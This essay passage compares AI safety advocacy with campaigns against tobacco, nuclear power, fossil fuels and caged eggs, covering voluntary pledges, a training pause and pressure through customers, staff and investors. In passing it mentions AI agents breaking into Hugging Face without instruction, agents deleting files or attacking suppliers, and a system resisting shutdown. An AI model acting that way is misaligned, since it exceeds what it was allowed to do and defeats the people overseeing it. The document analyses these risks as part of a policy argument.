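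Anti-smoking campaigners did later face a company that admitted the danger. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus that smoking causes cancer, and it later supported federal regulation. The resulting 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes but forbade it to ban them. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Protection Act" because limits on advertising and new products would help Philip Morris, which already sold the most cigarettes. Leading health groups supported the law anyway, and regulators gained new powers. AI campaigners may face a similar choice between a law that a leading developer would accept and a stricter one that might not pass.

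### Where exposure still works

AI companies have made many promises about safety, and campaigners can check whether the companies keep them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it removed that commitment, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. Both policies are public, so campaigners can compare them without leaked documents.

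Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. But that was also true in 2023, when the promise helped it earn trust. The November delay complicates the criticism, because Anthropic held back a model nine months after dropping the promise. But it no longer has to, so outsiders now depend on its judgement. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out, as Mowshowitz points out.

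Exposure worked more clearly against OpenAI's treatment of departing staff. In May 2024 Vox revealed that people who left could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and within about a week OpenAI released former staff from the restriction. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI's restriction on former staff is the closest parallel with tobacco, because it kept knowledge about risk from the public.

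Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have let outside evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. If a company funds high salaries for them, they depend on it, and if they earn far less than the company's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Journalists and campaigners could ask who pays the evaluators, what the company refused to show them, and whether they can publish without its permission.

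Amodei concedes the need for outside checks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that Anthropic's staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from its risk reports.

A broken promise is still less useful to advocates than tobacco's lies were. The cigarette companies had lied about whether their product killed people, so exposing the lies also helped establish the danger. A dropped pledge shows only that an AI company is unreliable, which is a good argument for replacing pledges with laws but won't convince anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous.

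### Voluntary pledges then and now

Companies in both industries have offered public pledges when regulation seemed possible.

| Pledge | Main promise | Who checks it | Penalty in the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Statement, 1954 | Fund research on smoking and health | A committee the industry paid for | None |
| Cigarette Advertising Code, 1964 | Stop aiming advertisements at young people | An administrator the industry hired | Fines of up to $100,000 |
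| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Test models before release and protect them from theft | Mostly the companies, with some outside testers | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | An auditor each company hires, and its own board | None |

The tobacco code was the only one with fines, but it still didn't last. Two large companies had left it by 1967, and cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until a ban passed by Congress took effect in January 1971.

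Companies have a mixed record of keeping the AI commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them, and the average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't credit them for undisclosed work.

The six companies that signed September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document has four layers:

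1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply.

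Companies had barely begun to carry out the accord by early December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines are at least specific enough for a journalist to check in February.

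The Accord may also have some indirect legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has punished firms that broke published privacy promises. It could do the same for broken safety promises, but may not want to. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to keep America ahead in AI. The vice president has praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

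Campaigners may get more from the Accord in Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January. The signatories said they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required" (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), so they would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of these controls.

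### Whether the admiration is new

Cigarettes were respectable in the middle of the twentieth century, as AI is now, though AI can seem a much harder target. AI has the prestige of scientific discovery, including a share of two Nobel Prizes in 2024, and its companies' growth matters to governments. The US Army put cigarettes in soldiers' rations, and advertisers boasted that doctors smoked Camels. In 1964, weeks after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the American Medical Association accepted $10 million from tobacco companies for research.

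Nuclear power in the 1950s is a closer match, since it also had the support of famous scientists and an enthusiastic government. In 1954 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1957 the commission also published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Insurers wouldn't cover a loss on that scale, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year, which capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. The official admission of danger had helped the industry get protection from the cost. This is why Amodei's opposition to weakening liability matters, and campaigners should notice if he or other executives change their position.

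AI is also less admired than the comparison suggests. The industry's prestige gives its leaders access to the White House. Officials and investors are enthusiastic about AI, but the Quinnipiac polls found that most Americans are not. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quotes an assessment that voters in November's midterm elections were "unhappy about AI".

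Nuclear power's standing with officials protected it for a long time, partly because the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate reactors. Critics attacked this arrangement for years before Congress split the commission in 1974. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar conflict, since it must keep America in the lead and also report on AI's risks. Campaigners could ask Congress to give the risk reporting to someone else.

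## Opposing a technology that people use and value

Most Americans are wary of AI, but about half use chatbots. Anyone who wants to restrict the technology has to contend with the many people who benefit from it. Anti-smoking campaigners had a similar problem in the 1960s, when about four in ten American adults smoked. Over several decades they made smoking a habit that most people avoid and many dislike, and AI campaigners might hope to do the same with AI.

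### How smoking stopped being normal

Denormalisation means making a once ordinary product or habit socially unacceptable. California's tobacco control programme pursued it deliberately. According to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*, the programme wanted an environment in which tobacco "becomes less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible", and expected people's behaviour to follow. Four things did much of the work, though not always in this order:

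1. Research on second-hand smoke weakened the defence that smoking was a personal choice.
2. Smoke-free laws took smoking out of offices, restaurants and trains, so smokers lit up less often and other people saw it less.
3. Taxes raised the price. In rich countries a 10% price rise typically cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%.
4. Limits on advertising and shop displays removed the signs that smoking was normal. Ashtrays in public places had once been such a sign, as *From social accessory to societal disapproval* points out.

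As smoking became rarer, fewer voters had a reason to oppose the next restriction. Quitting also spread between people. *Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation* reports that groups of connected people appear to quit together. It also reports that the smoking rate in England fell from 24% in 2007, when the country banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces, to 14% in 2018. The ban doesn't explain the whole decline, because over the same period taxes rose, shops had to hide their cigarettes, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes.

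A survey at a university in Queensland shows how easy restrictions become late in this process. The university had just banned smoking on campus, and 79% of respondents agreed that all its outdoor areas should be smoke-free. *University Staff and Students' Attitudes towards a Completely Smoke-Free Campus* attributes this support to the cumulative effect of more than a decade of bans across the state. But only 6.5% of respondents smoked, so hardly any of them had to give anything up.

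Denormalising smoking also hurt people. In Scotland, smoking is now concentrated in the poorest areas, and people who were already marginalised bear most of the stigma, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*.

### What the strategy needed

The campaign against smoking depended on three facts about cigarettes:

- Few people defended them as good for the public. Tobacco had farmers, tax revenue and smokers' pleasure on its side, but nobody could seriously claim that it made society healthier or more productive.
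- Ordinary use did the harm. Cigarettes killed people who smoked them exactly as the makers intended, so less smoking meant less disease.
- Anyone could tell whether a person was smoking, which made the rules easy to enforce.

AI has many more defenders. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to encourage its use for scientific and medical advances, although 78% thought they were trying to replace workers. People expect less benefit for themselves. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) reports that 41% of adults didn't think AI could have any positive impact on their own lives. People do believe AI can benefit the public, but they may hold that belief less strongly than the companies would like.

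Ordinary uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, expose nobody to the danger of extinction. That danger comes from building more capable systems and from the rare user who wants to do damage. Some present harms do resemble those of tobacco, because they come from ordinary use. Companion chatbots, for example, can hurt a teenager who uses them as intended. Campaigners could plausibly make it unacceptable to sell such products to children, and few adults would feel they had lost anything, since only 4% of American adults use any chatbot for companionship (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

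It is also hard to tell who is using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. A rule against using AI would therefore be much harder to enforce than a smoking ban, except in places such as exam rooms.

### Wide use and wide distrust

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports the results of a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults, conducted for its researchers in June 2026. It found that 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used, while 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. The most common reasons for limiting it were concern about privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working as they already did (22%), neither of which has much to do with catastrophe.

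American surveys show a similar mixture. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) tracks whether AI's growing role in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post that asked separately about society and about people's own lives.

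| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 49% use chatbots, 24% daily (Gottfried and colleagues) | 41% used AI for work or education in the past year; 33% hadn't knowingly used it at all (ONS) |
| **General view** | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited (McClain and Park) | 52% see more risks, 34% more benefits (King's College London) |
| **Effect on society** | 57% bad, 42% good (The Pulse of NH) | 38% see more risks, 13% more benefits, 43% equal (ONS) |
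| **Effect on oneself** | 50% good, 49% bad (The Pulse of NH) | 36% expect to benefit, 27% don't (ONS) |

The two British results on risks and benefits probably differ less than they appear to. The ONS let people answer that risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did. If the King's College London survey didn't offer that option, many people who would have chosen it would have had to pick either risks or benefits.

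*Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* distinguishes how common people think a behaviour is from how much they think others approve of it. Denormalisation works by lowering both. With AI, use and approval have moved in opposite directions. The share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though a change in the question may account for some of the increase. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older people do, it rose from 31% to 55%.

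Cigarettes also remained popular after most Americans came to believe they caused cancer. In 1958, 44% of Americans told Gallup that smoking caused cancer. By 1968, 78% did, but about four in ten adults still smoked. Most of the fall in smoking came later. So AI's popularity as a product doesn't prove that people will always defend it.

The bigger difference is that one person who stops using AI barely affects frontier development, whereas a smoker who quits lowers their own risk and that of anyone who shares a room with them. A company trains an AI model once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for, so the model is just as capable after a user leaves. The company also loses little money, since many users pay nothing and a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. In February only 6% of American adults said they used Claude, yet its developer, Anthropic, was already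 among the leading AI companies because it sells mainly to businesses. An organised boycott with a demand for one company might do more.

Shaming users would also put off possible supporters, since many people who use AI already distrust it. Campaigners would do better to copy the part of tobacco denormalisation that *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* describes as delegitimising the industry's activities and tactics. They could try to make it unacceptable for a company to train a more capable model before outsiders have tested the last one. Users would not have to change their habits, and about six in ten Americans already lack confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

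### Why the harmful part is hard to ban

The obvious compromise of banning only the dangerous part of AI is difficult because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is a clear example.

An AI system can look for flaws by reading a program's code for mistakes, such as a place where the program will accept more data than it has room to store. It then writes an input that should trigger the mistake and runs the program to see whether it fails. In 2024 an AI agent built by Google found a similar flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. An attacker who found the flaw first would have followed the same steps, then needed only to turn the failure into a way of taking control.

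Congress banned most flavoured cigarettes in 2009, and an inspector can enforce that by looking at what a shop sells. Nobody can inspect a model and remove its ability to attack while leaving its ability to defend. The law can still try to separate good uses from bad ones in other ways:

| Method | Where it falls short |
|---|---|
| Punish people who break into computers | This is already a crime, and police have to find the attacker after the damage |
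| Require models to refuse harmful requests | Attackers can pretend to be testing their own software, and strict refusals also block defenders |
| Give the full capability only to approved defenders | Small software projects may not get approval, and approved users can still misuse it |

All three also assume that the danger comes from the person giving the instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been told to do it, so checking the user's intentions wouldn't have helped.

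Chemical weapons show that governments can regulate a dual-use technology by its purpose. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but Germany used it as a weapon in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets countries make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes but not for weapons, and inspectors visit factories that handle the most worrying ones. Syria used chlorine against its own towns after joining, but the convention has helped countries destroy their declared stockpiles. AI lacks some of what made these controls possible. An army needs tonnes of a chemical and a plant to make it, whereas a thief could carry a copied model on a few hard drives. But training a new frontier model takes enormous data centres, which is one reason some campaigners prefer to restrict training.

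### Keeping today's models and stopping there

More than 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a protest organised by activist Michael Trazzi. His organisation wants an international agreement that includes China to pause the training of larger and more capable models. Existing models would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*.

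This proposal addresses ordinary users' concerns well, because someone who relies on a chatbot to write emails would still have it the next day. It also restricts what a few companies do rather than what half the population does. But such a pause would be difficult to word and check, and it would not remove the risk from existing models, including those that can already find software flaws.

The main objection to a pause is that people would lose benefits they don't have yet. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, a pause would delay economic growth and leave some people to die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have treated. Opponents of a pause can bring a current patient to a hearing to make this case, even though nobody can yet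 name the people a future drug would save.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of those benefits. Suppose a two-year pause delays all the lives that better AI would save by two years. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Counting only people now alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than the figure in the last column:

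| Deaths that better AI would prevent each year | Cost of a two-year pause | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 lives | 0.002 |
| 6 million, a tenth of all deaths | 12 million lives | 0.15 |
| 60 million, all deaths | 120 million lives | 1.5 |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may think even a 1.5-point reduction is achievable, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would reject the pause in the second row. But a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk, and it may not. If researchers learn nothing about controlling AI during those two years, the pause only postpones the danger along with the benefits. If less careful developers use the time to catch up, it could increase the danger. However, if existing models and narrower tools could deliver some of the same gains, the table overstates what a pause would give up.

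Voters may care less about forgone gains than officials and investors do. In the AP-NORC poll from October, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting technological innovation (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But the poll didn't ask them to choose between the two, and someone who is sick might put innovation first.

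### Whether narrow AI could be the solar power

Fossil fuels are a better comparison than cigarettes for a product that benefits nearly everyone. They heat homes, move food and run hospitals, and few people would have given those things up to slow climate change. Fossil fuels differ from AI in that their ordinary use causes the harm, but climate campaigners also had to oppose something the public valued. Shame did not solve that problem, and cheaper substitutes helped more.

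In 1975 a solar panel cost about 400 times what it did in 2023, according to Second Thoughts, which argues that the public would never have accepted today's green mandates with the technology of the 1970s. Policy helped bring the price down. In 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for twenty years, which created demand. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, expanded to meet it, and panel prices fell by roughly 20% each time total production doubled. Cheaper panels made stricter climate targets easier to defend, and governments had the support of a growing solar industry. Campaigners could ask for popular subsidies before asking for unpopular limits. Even so, global fossil fuel emissions were still rising in 2024.

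Narrow AI is the most likely candidate for a similar role. A narrow system does one kind of task, unlike a general model that can write, plan and operate a computer. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which helps biologists study diseases, but it cannot hack computers. If governments paid for many more such tools, campaigners would have an answer when someone asked what a pause would do to cancer research. The companies and labs that make these tools might also become a lobby with no stake in ever larger general models.

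But solar power succeeded because electricity from a panel runs a kettle just as well as electricity from coal. A narrow tool like AlphaFold can't replace a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them at work, and companies want general models because one system can do many jobs. A narrow tool also needs good data on its task. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over about fifty years, and most kinds of work have no such collection.

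Clean energy is now often cheaper or better than fossil fuels, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper or better than unsafe AI. That may be too pessimistic about everyday safety, since a business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files or attack its suppliers. The doubt is more convincing for rare disasters, because a buyer can't tell from a year of good service whether a system would resist shutdown in unusual circumstances. The market therefore gives developers less reason to prevent such failures.

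Narrow tools can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at a drug company took a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to search for them instead. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A system that only finds software flaws would also be narrow, and it could also be dangerous.

Narrow AI would also have to replace general AI almost completely. Each coal plant that closes reduces warming a little, even if others stay open. But if narrow tools took 90% of the AI market and one company used revenue from the remaining 10% to build a general system it couldn't control, the catastrophe could still happen. Narrow AI is therefore better suited to reducing what people would lose under a limit on frontier training than to replacing the limit.

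Safety techniques for general models might be a better substitute than narrow AI, because users could keep the product they want. The closest environmental precedent is the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust without changing how anyone drives. In 1970, before converters were cheap, Congress ordered car makers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within a few years. The car makers won delays, but most new American cars had converters by 1975. Inspectors could check compliance by measuring exhaust emissions, whereas nobody can yet measure whether an AI company has cut the risk of losing control of its models by 90%.

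## Pressure on companies through customers, staff and investors

Shaming millions of AI users would probably achieve little, but campaigners can also target one company at a time. A corporate campaign pressures a company through its brand, customers, staff or investors until it makes a specific public commitment. Animal welfare groups have used this method for years to get hens out of cages, and some AI campaigners now copy them.

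### How a cage-free campaign works

In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League, an American animal welfare group, met executives of the supermarket chain Carrefour near Paris and asked them to stop selling eggs from caged hens. If they refused, he said, protesters in chicken costumes would turn up at Carrefour's offices and shops, and advertisements would link its name with cruelty. They couldn't agree on a deadline that day, but a few months later Carrefour promised to go cage-free in France, and the other leading French retailers soon followed. This account comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such campaigns.

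A typical campaign has seven steps:

1. Choose a company that buys many eggs and has a brand to protect. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, The Humane League considers a company more vulnerable if its competitors have already changed.
2. Make one request that the company can afford. American groups used to ask for several different things, until most of them agreed to concentrate on cages.
3. Show the company the planned campaign before starting it. Most companies that make a pledge do so in negotiations, without a public campaign.
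4. If the company refuses, escalate. Campaigners have used petitions, protests outside restaurants, advertisements near headquarters, shareholder resolutions and letters from film stars.
5. Get a public pledge with a deadline.
6. Take that pledge to the company's competitors. McDonald's promised in September 2015 to go cage-free in North America, and Taco Bell and Wendy's followed within months.
7. Check whether the company keeps its promise, and name it publicly if it doesn't.

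Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* credits these methods with pledges from more than 200 American companies in about two years. But the groups had already spent a decade on undercover investigations, university campaigns and a California ballot measure. The foundation also concedes that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable once the first big companies signed.

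### How many pledges companies have kept

The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition that The Humane League founded, says it has won more than 3,000 corporate commitments. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024. The figure covers 1,147 companies. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* puts the fulfillment rate at 96% in Europe and 77% in North America.

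The 92% is a share of companies, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a national supermarket. A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that it has switched, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. The figure also leaves out the more than 1,000 pledges due in 2025, the largest group.

Some big companies have missed that later deadline. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, one of America's largest grocers, missed it. The food companies Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their pledges without announcing it, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026).

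Companies' record on cage-free egg pledges is worst in Asia. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release about an advocates' protest in Bangkok, names ten multinationals that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but haven't confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever reached 100% in Europe and North America and now says it will end its global pledge. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) finds that most companies with pledges for China have not met them.

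The share of laying hens that are cage-free is a better measure of the overall effect. In the US, it has risen from about 6% in 2014, when the campaigns began in earnest, to nearly half now. Laws in California and other states account for some of that increase, but hens are still far better off with a pledge that half the companies keep than with no pledge.

### Why food companies gave way

Carrefour sells eggs but doesn't keep hens, so it could go cage-free by buying different eggs, and the farmers had to build the new barns. The extra cost was also low, at about 1.6 cents an egg according to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*. At that rate, a chain that uses 100 million eggs a year would pay an extra $1.6 million. A large company might well pay that to avoid months of protests outside its restaurants.

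Each pledge also made the next one easier to win. Farmers who expected more orders built more cage-free barns, so the next company had less reason to say it couldn't find the eggs. A company that switched was unlikely to lose many customers to its rivals, since few shoppers would change supermarkets over a cent or two. Its rivals then had to explain why they were still buying from farms with cages.

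The same groups have found it harder to help chickens raised for meat, which tests how much the low cost mattered. Their standard request has five requirements, including more space and better housing, and it affects a chicken restaurant's main product. By 2024 the alliance had won more than 2,500 cage-free commitments but only about 600 for meat chickens. The meat campaign started later, which explains part of the gap, but campaigners had expected their work on eggs to speed it up more than it did.

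### Why a pause is a harder request

In 2023 Jamie Harris argued in *Corporate campaigns work* that AI safety advocates should learn from past corporate campaigns, because negotiation and pressure had changed companies in many industries. The idea is attractive because a company can change its policy in a week, while a law may take years. There are also so few frontier developers that campaigners could meet all of them, whereas Open Philanthropy reports that fragmented industries, such as India's egg trade, are hard to campaign against.

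A frontier developer makes the product that campaigners object to. Asking it to stop training more capable models is like asking an egg farmer to give up hens. Stopping would cost the developer far more than any likely damage to its brand.

Each refusal is also more serious when there are few companies. Every cage-free pledge frees some hens even if other supermarkets refuse, but a pause in AI development can fail if a single developer carries on.

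The biggest difference is in how competitors respond. When one supermarket goes cage-free, the others come under pressure to copy it, but rivals can overtake an AI developer that stops, so the first pledge to stop would give them a reason to carry on.

These objections apply to a pause, not to every request. The Midas Project, which runs corporate campaigns for AI safety, began with a much smaller request. It chose Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents, as its first target because the company had told the public almost nothing about how it would assess the agents' risks (Johnston, 2024, *Announcing The Midas Project*).

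### What AI campaigns have won

The case most like the last step of an egg campaign involves xAI. In February 2025 the company published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the framework in August. Journalists had also criticised the delay, so the group can't claim all the credit. But it could point to a written promise with a deadline, and anyone could check whether the framework had been published.

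Protests at company offices have mostly asked for more. The figures for 2026 below come from Transformer and Hindustan Times.

| Action | Request | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | Publish safety reports on time, as promised | About 60 people | Google said it was keeping its commitments |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Anthropic should stop; Google DeepMind should stop if its rivals would | A handful of people, for between a week and a month | Neither company agreed |
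| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | Chief executives should promise to pause if everyone else does | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | No reported pledge |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, July 2026 | Stop training more capable models | Over 200 | No reported pledge |

The first request in the table suited a corporate campaign because Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety work, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty protesters were too few to embarrass the company over this. The hunger strikers attracted much more press attention relative to their number, but fasting works by making a company look callous, and a company can express concern for the strikers' health without changing anything.

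Egg campaigners protest outside restaurants, where customers see them, but AI companies' offices have no customers for protesters to put off. In August 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 13 students had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Employees and lobbyists were there to see it, but few ChatGPT users were.

QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, reached far more people. Dozens of mostly left-leaning young Americans started it in late January 2026. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump, and that the immigration agency was using OpenAI's technology. About 17,000 people had signed up by mid-February, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

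The boycott then grew because of a dispute over military AI. Anthropic had asked for legal guarantees that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hours after those talks failed, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal (Euronews, 2026). Within a week, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) notes that the count included people who had only shared news of the boycott. No outsider seems to have checked the number, and Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* couldn't verify an earlier figure.

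Even a much larger boycott would have cost OpenAI little. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives the example of 10 million people leaving. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

In early March, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and said the company would add wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans, but the deal still went ahead. The boycott probably contributed to this concession, but OpenAI's own staff may have too, since hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the boycott still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing.

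As far as catastrophic risk is concerned, the boycott mainly moved users from one frontier developer to another, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. That rewards a company for refusing a customer's terms, which may encourage others to do so, but it doesn't slow any developer down. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) has since called for people to give up generative AI altogether. He argues that companies are knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent, though he doesn't worry much about extinction. His boycott wouldn't benefit a rival developer, but it would be much harder for people who use a chatbot every day, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* points out that leaving even one chatbot is harder than changing brands of drink.

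### Who has the most leverage

**Customers.** ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of the boycott, so OpenAI could replace most of those who left. Dana Fisher, a sociologist cited by Attack of the Fanboy, says a small number of cancellations rarely sways a company, but a large enough number can. Consumers can damage a company's reputation more easily than its revenue, and reputation matters more when the company is about to sell shares.

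A bank or supermarket that uses AI is in much the same position as Carrefour was when campaigners pressed it over eggs. It has a brand to protect, it buys the product instead of making it, and it can often change supplier. Campaigners could ask it to buy only from developers that let outsiders test their models and publish the results. Each large contract is worth thousands of subscriptions, and companies that handle private data already have reasons to be cautious. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for AI, and buyers can also press developers to drop restrictions. When Anthropic insisted on limits to how its models could be used, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

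**Staff.** Companies compete hard for the few people who can build frontier models, and many of those people share the campaigners' concerns, as the signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter show. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, long after the protest had ended.

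Staff don't always use this power to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. They were also waiting for a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. Employees who want a slowdown would have to organise against their own financial interest. Their time to organise may also be limited, because they will be easier to replace if AI systems take over more of the research.

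**Investors.** Cage-free egg campaigners bought shares in the companies they targeted and filed resolutions, sometimes with support from large funds. This would be difficult at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the founders control most of the votes. A better precedent might be Engine No. 1, a small fund that won three seats on Exxon's board in 2021 by persuading other shareholders that Exxon was risking their money by ignoring the shift away from oil. AI investors could similarly demand to know what a company would owe if its AI agents broke into a hospital's computers. They are much less likely to demand a pause, since most of them bought their shares expecting fast growth.

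### Small requests and a conditional halt

Pressure through customers, staff and investors suits requests that an AI company can meet with little sacrifice and that outsiders can check. A campaign could ask a developer to publish its safety test results on the day it releases a model, let evaluators report without its approval, or keep a promise it has already made. Rivals gain almost nothing when a company agrees to such a request, and campaigners can then ask them to do the same. Published results give regulators, customers and staff evidence to act on, although publishing them doesn't make a model safe.

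Even small requests can have bad side effects. Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, warns that changing the right incentives is harder than it seems. If campaigners criticise only companies that break promises, a company is safest promising nothing. Food companies that deleted their cage-free pledges may have reasoned this way. AI campaigners should therefore be at least as hard on a developer that has published no safety policy as on one that has fallen short of its own. They should also expect resistance. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project. Johnston discusses the subpoena on the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

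A company is very unlikely to halt alone, so some protesters ask each one to promise that it will stop if its rivals credibly do the same. This addresses the fear of losing the lead, because no company would have to stop before its rivals did. Chief executives who say that only competition prevents a pause should be willing to make this promise, and would have to give another reason if they refused.

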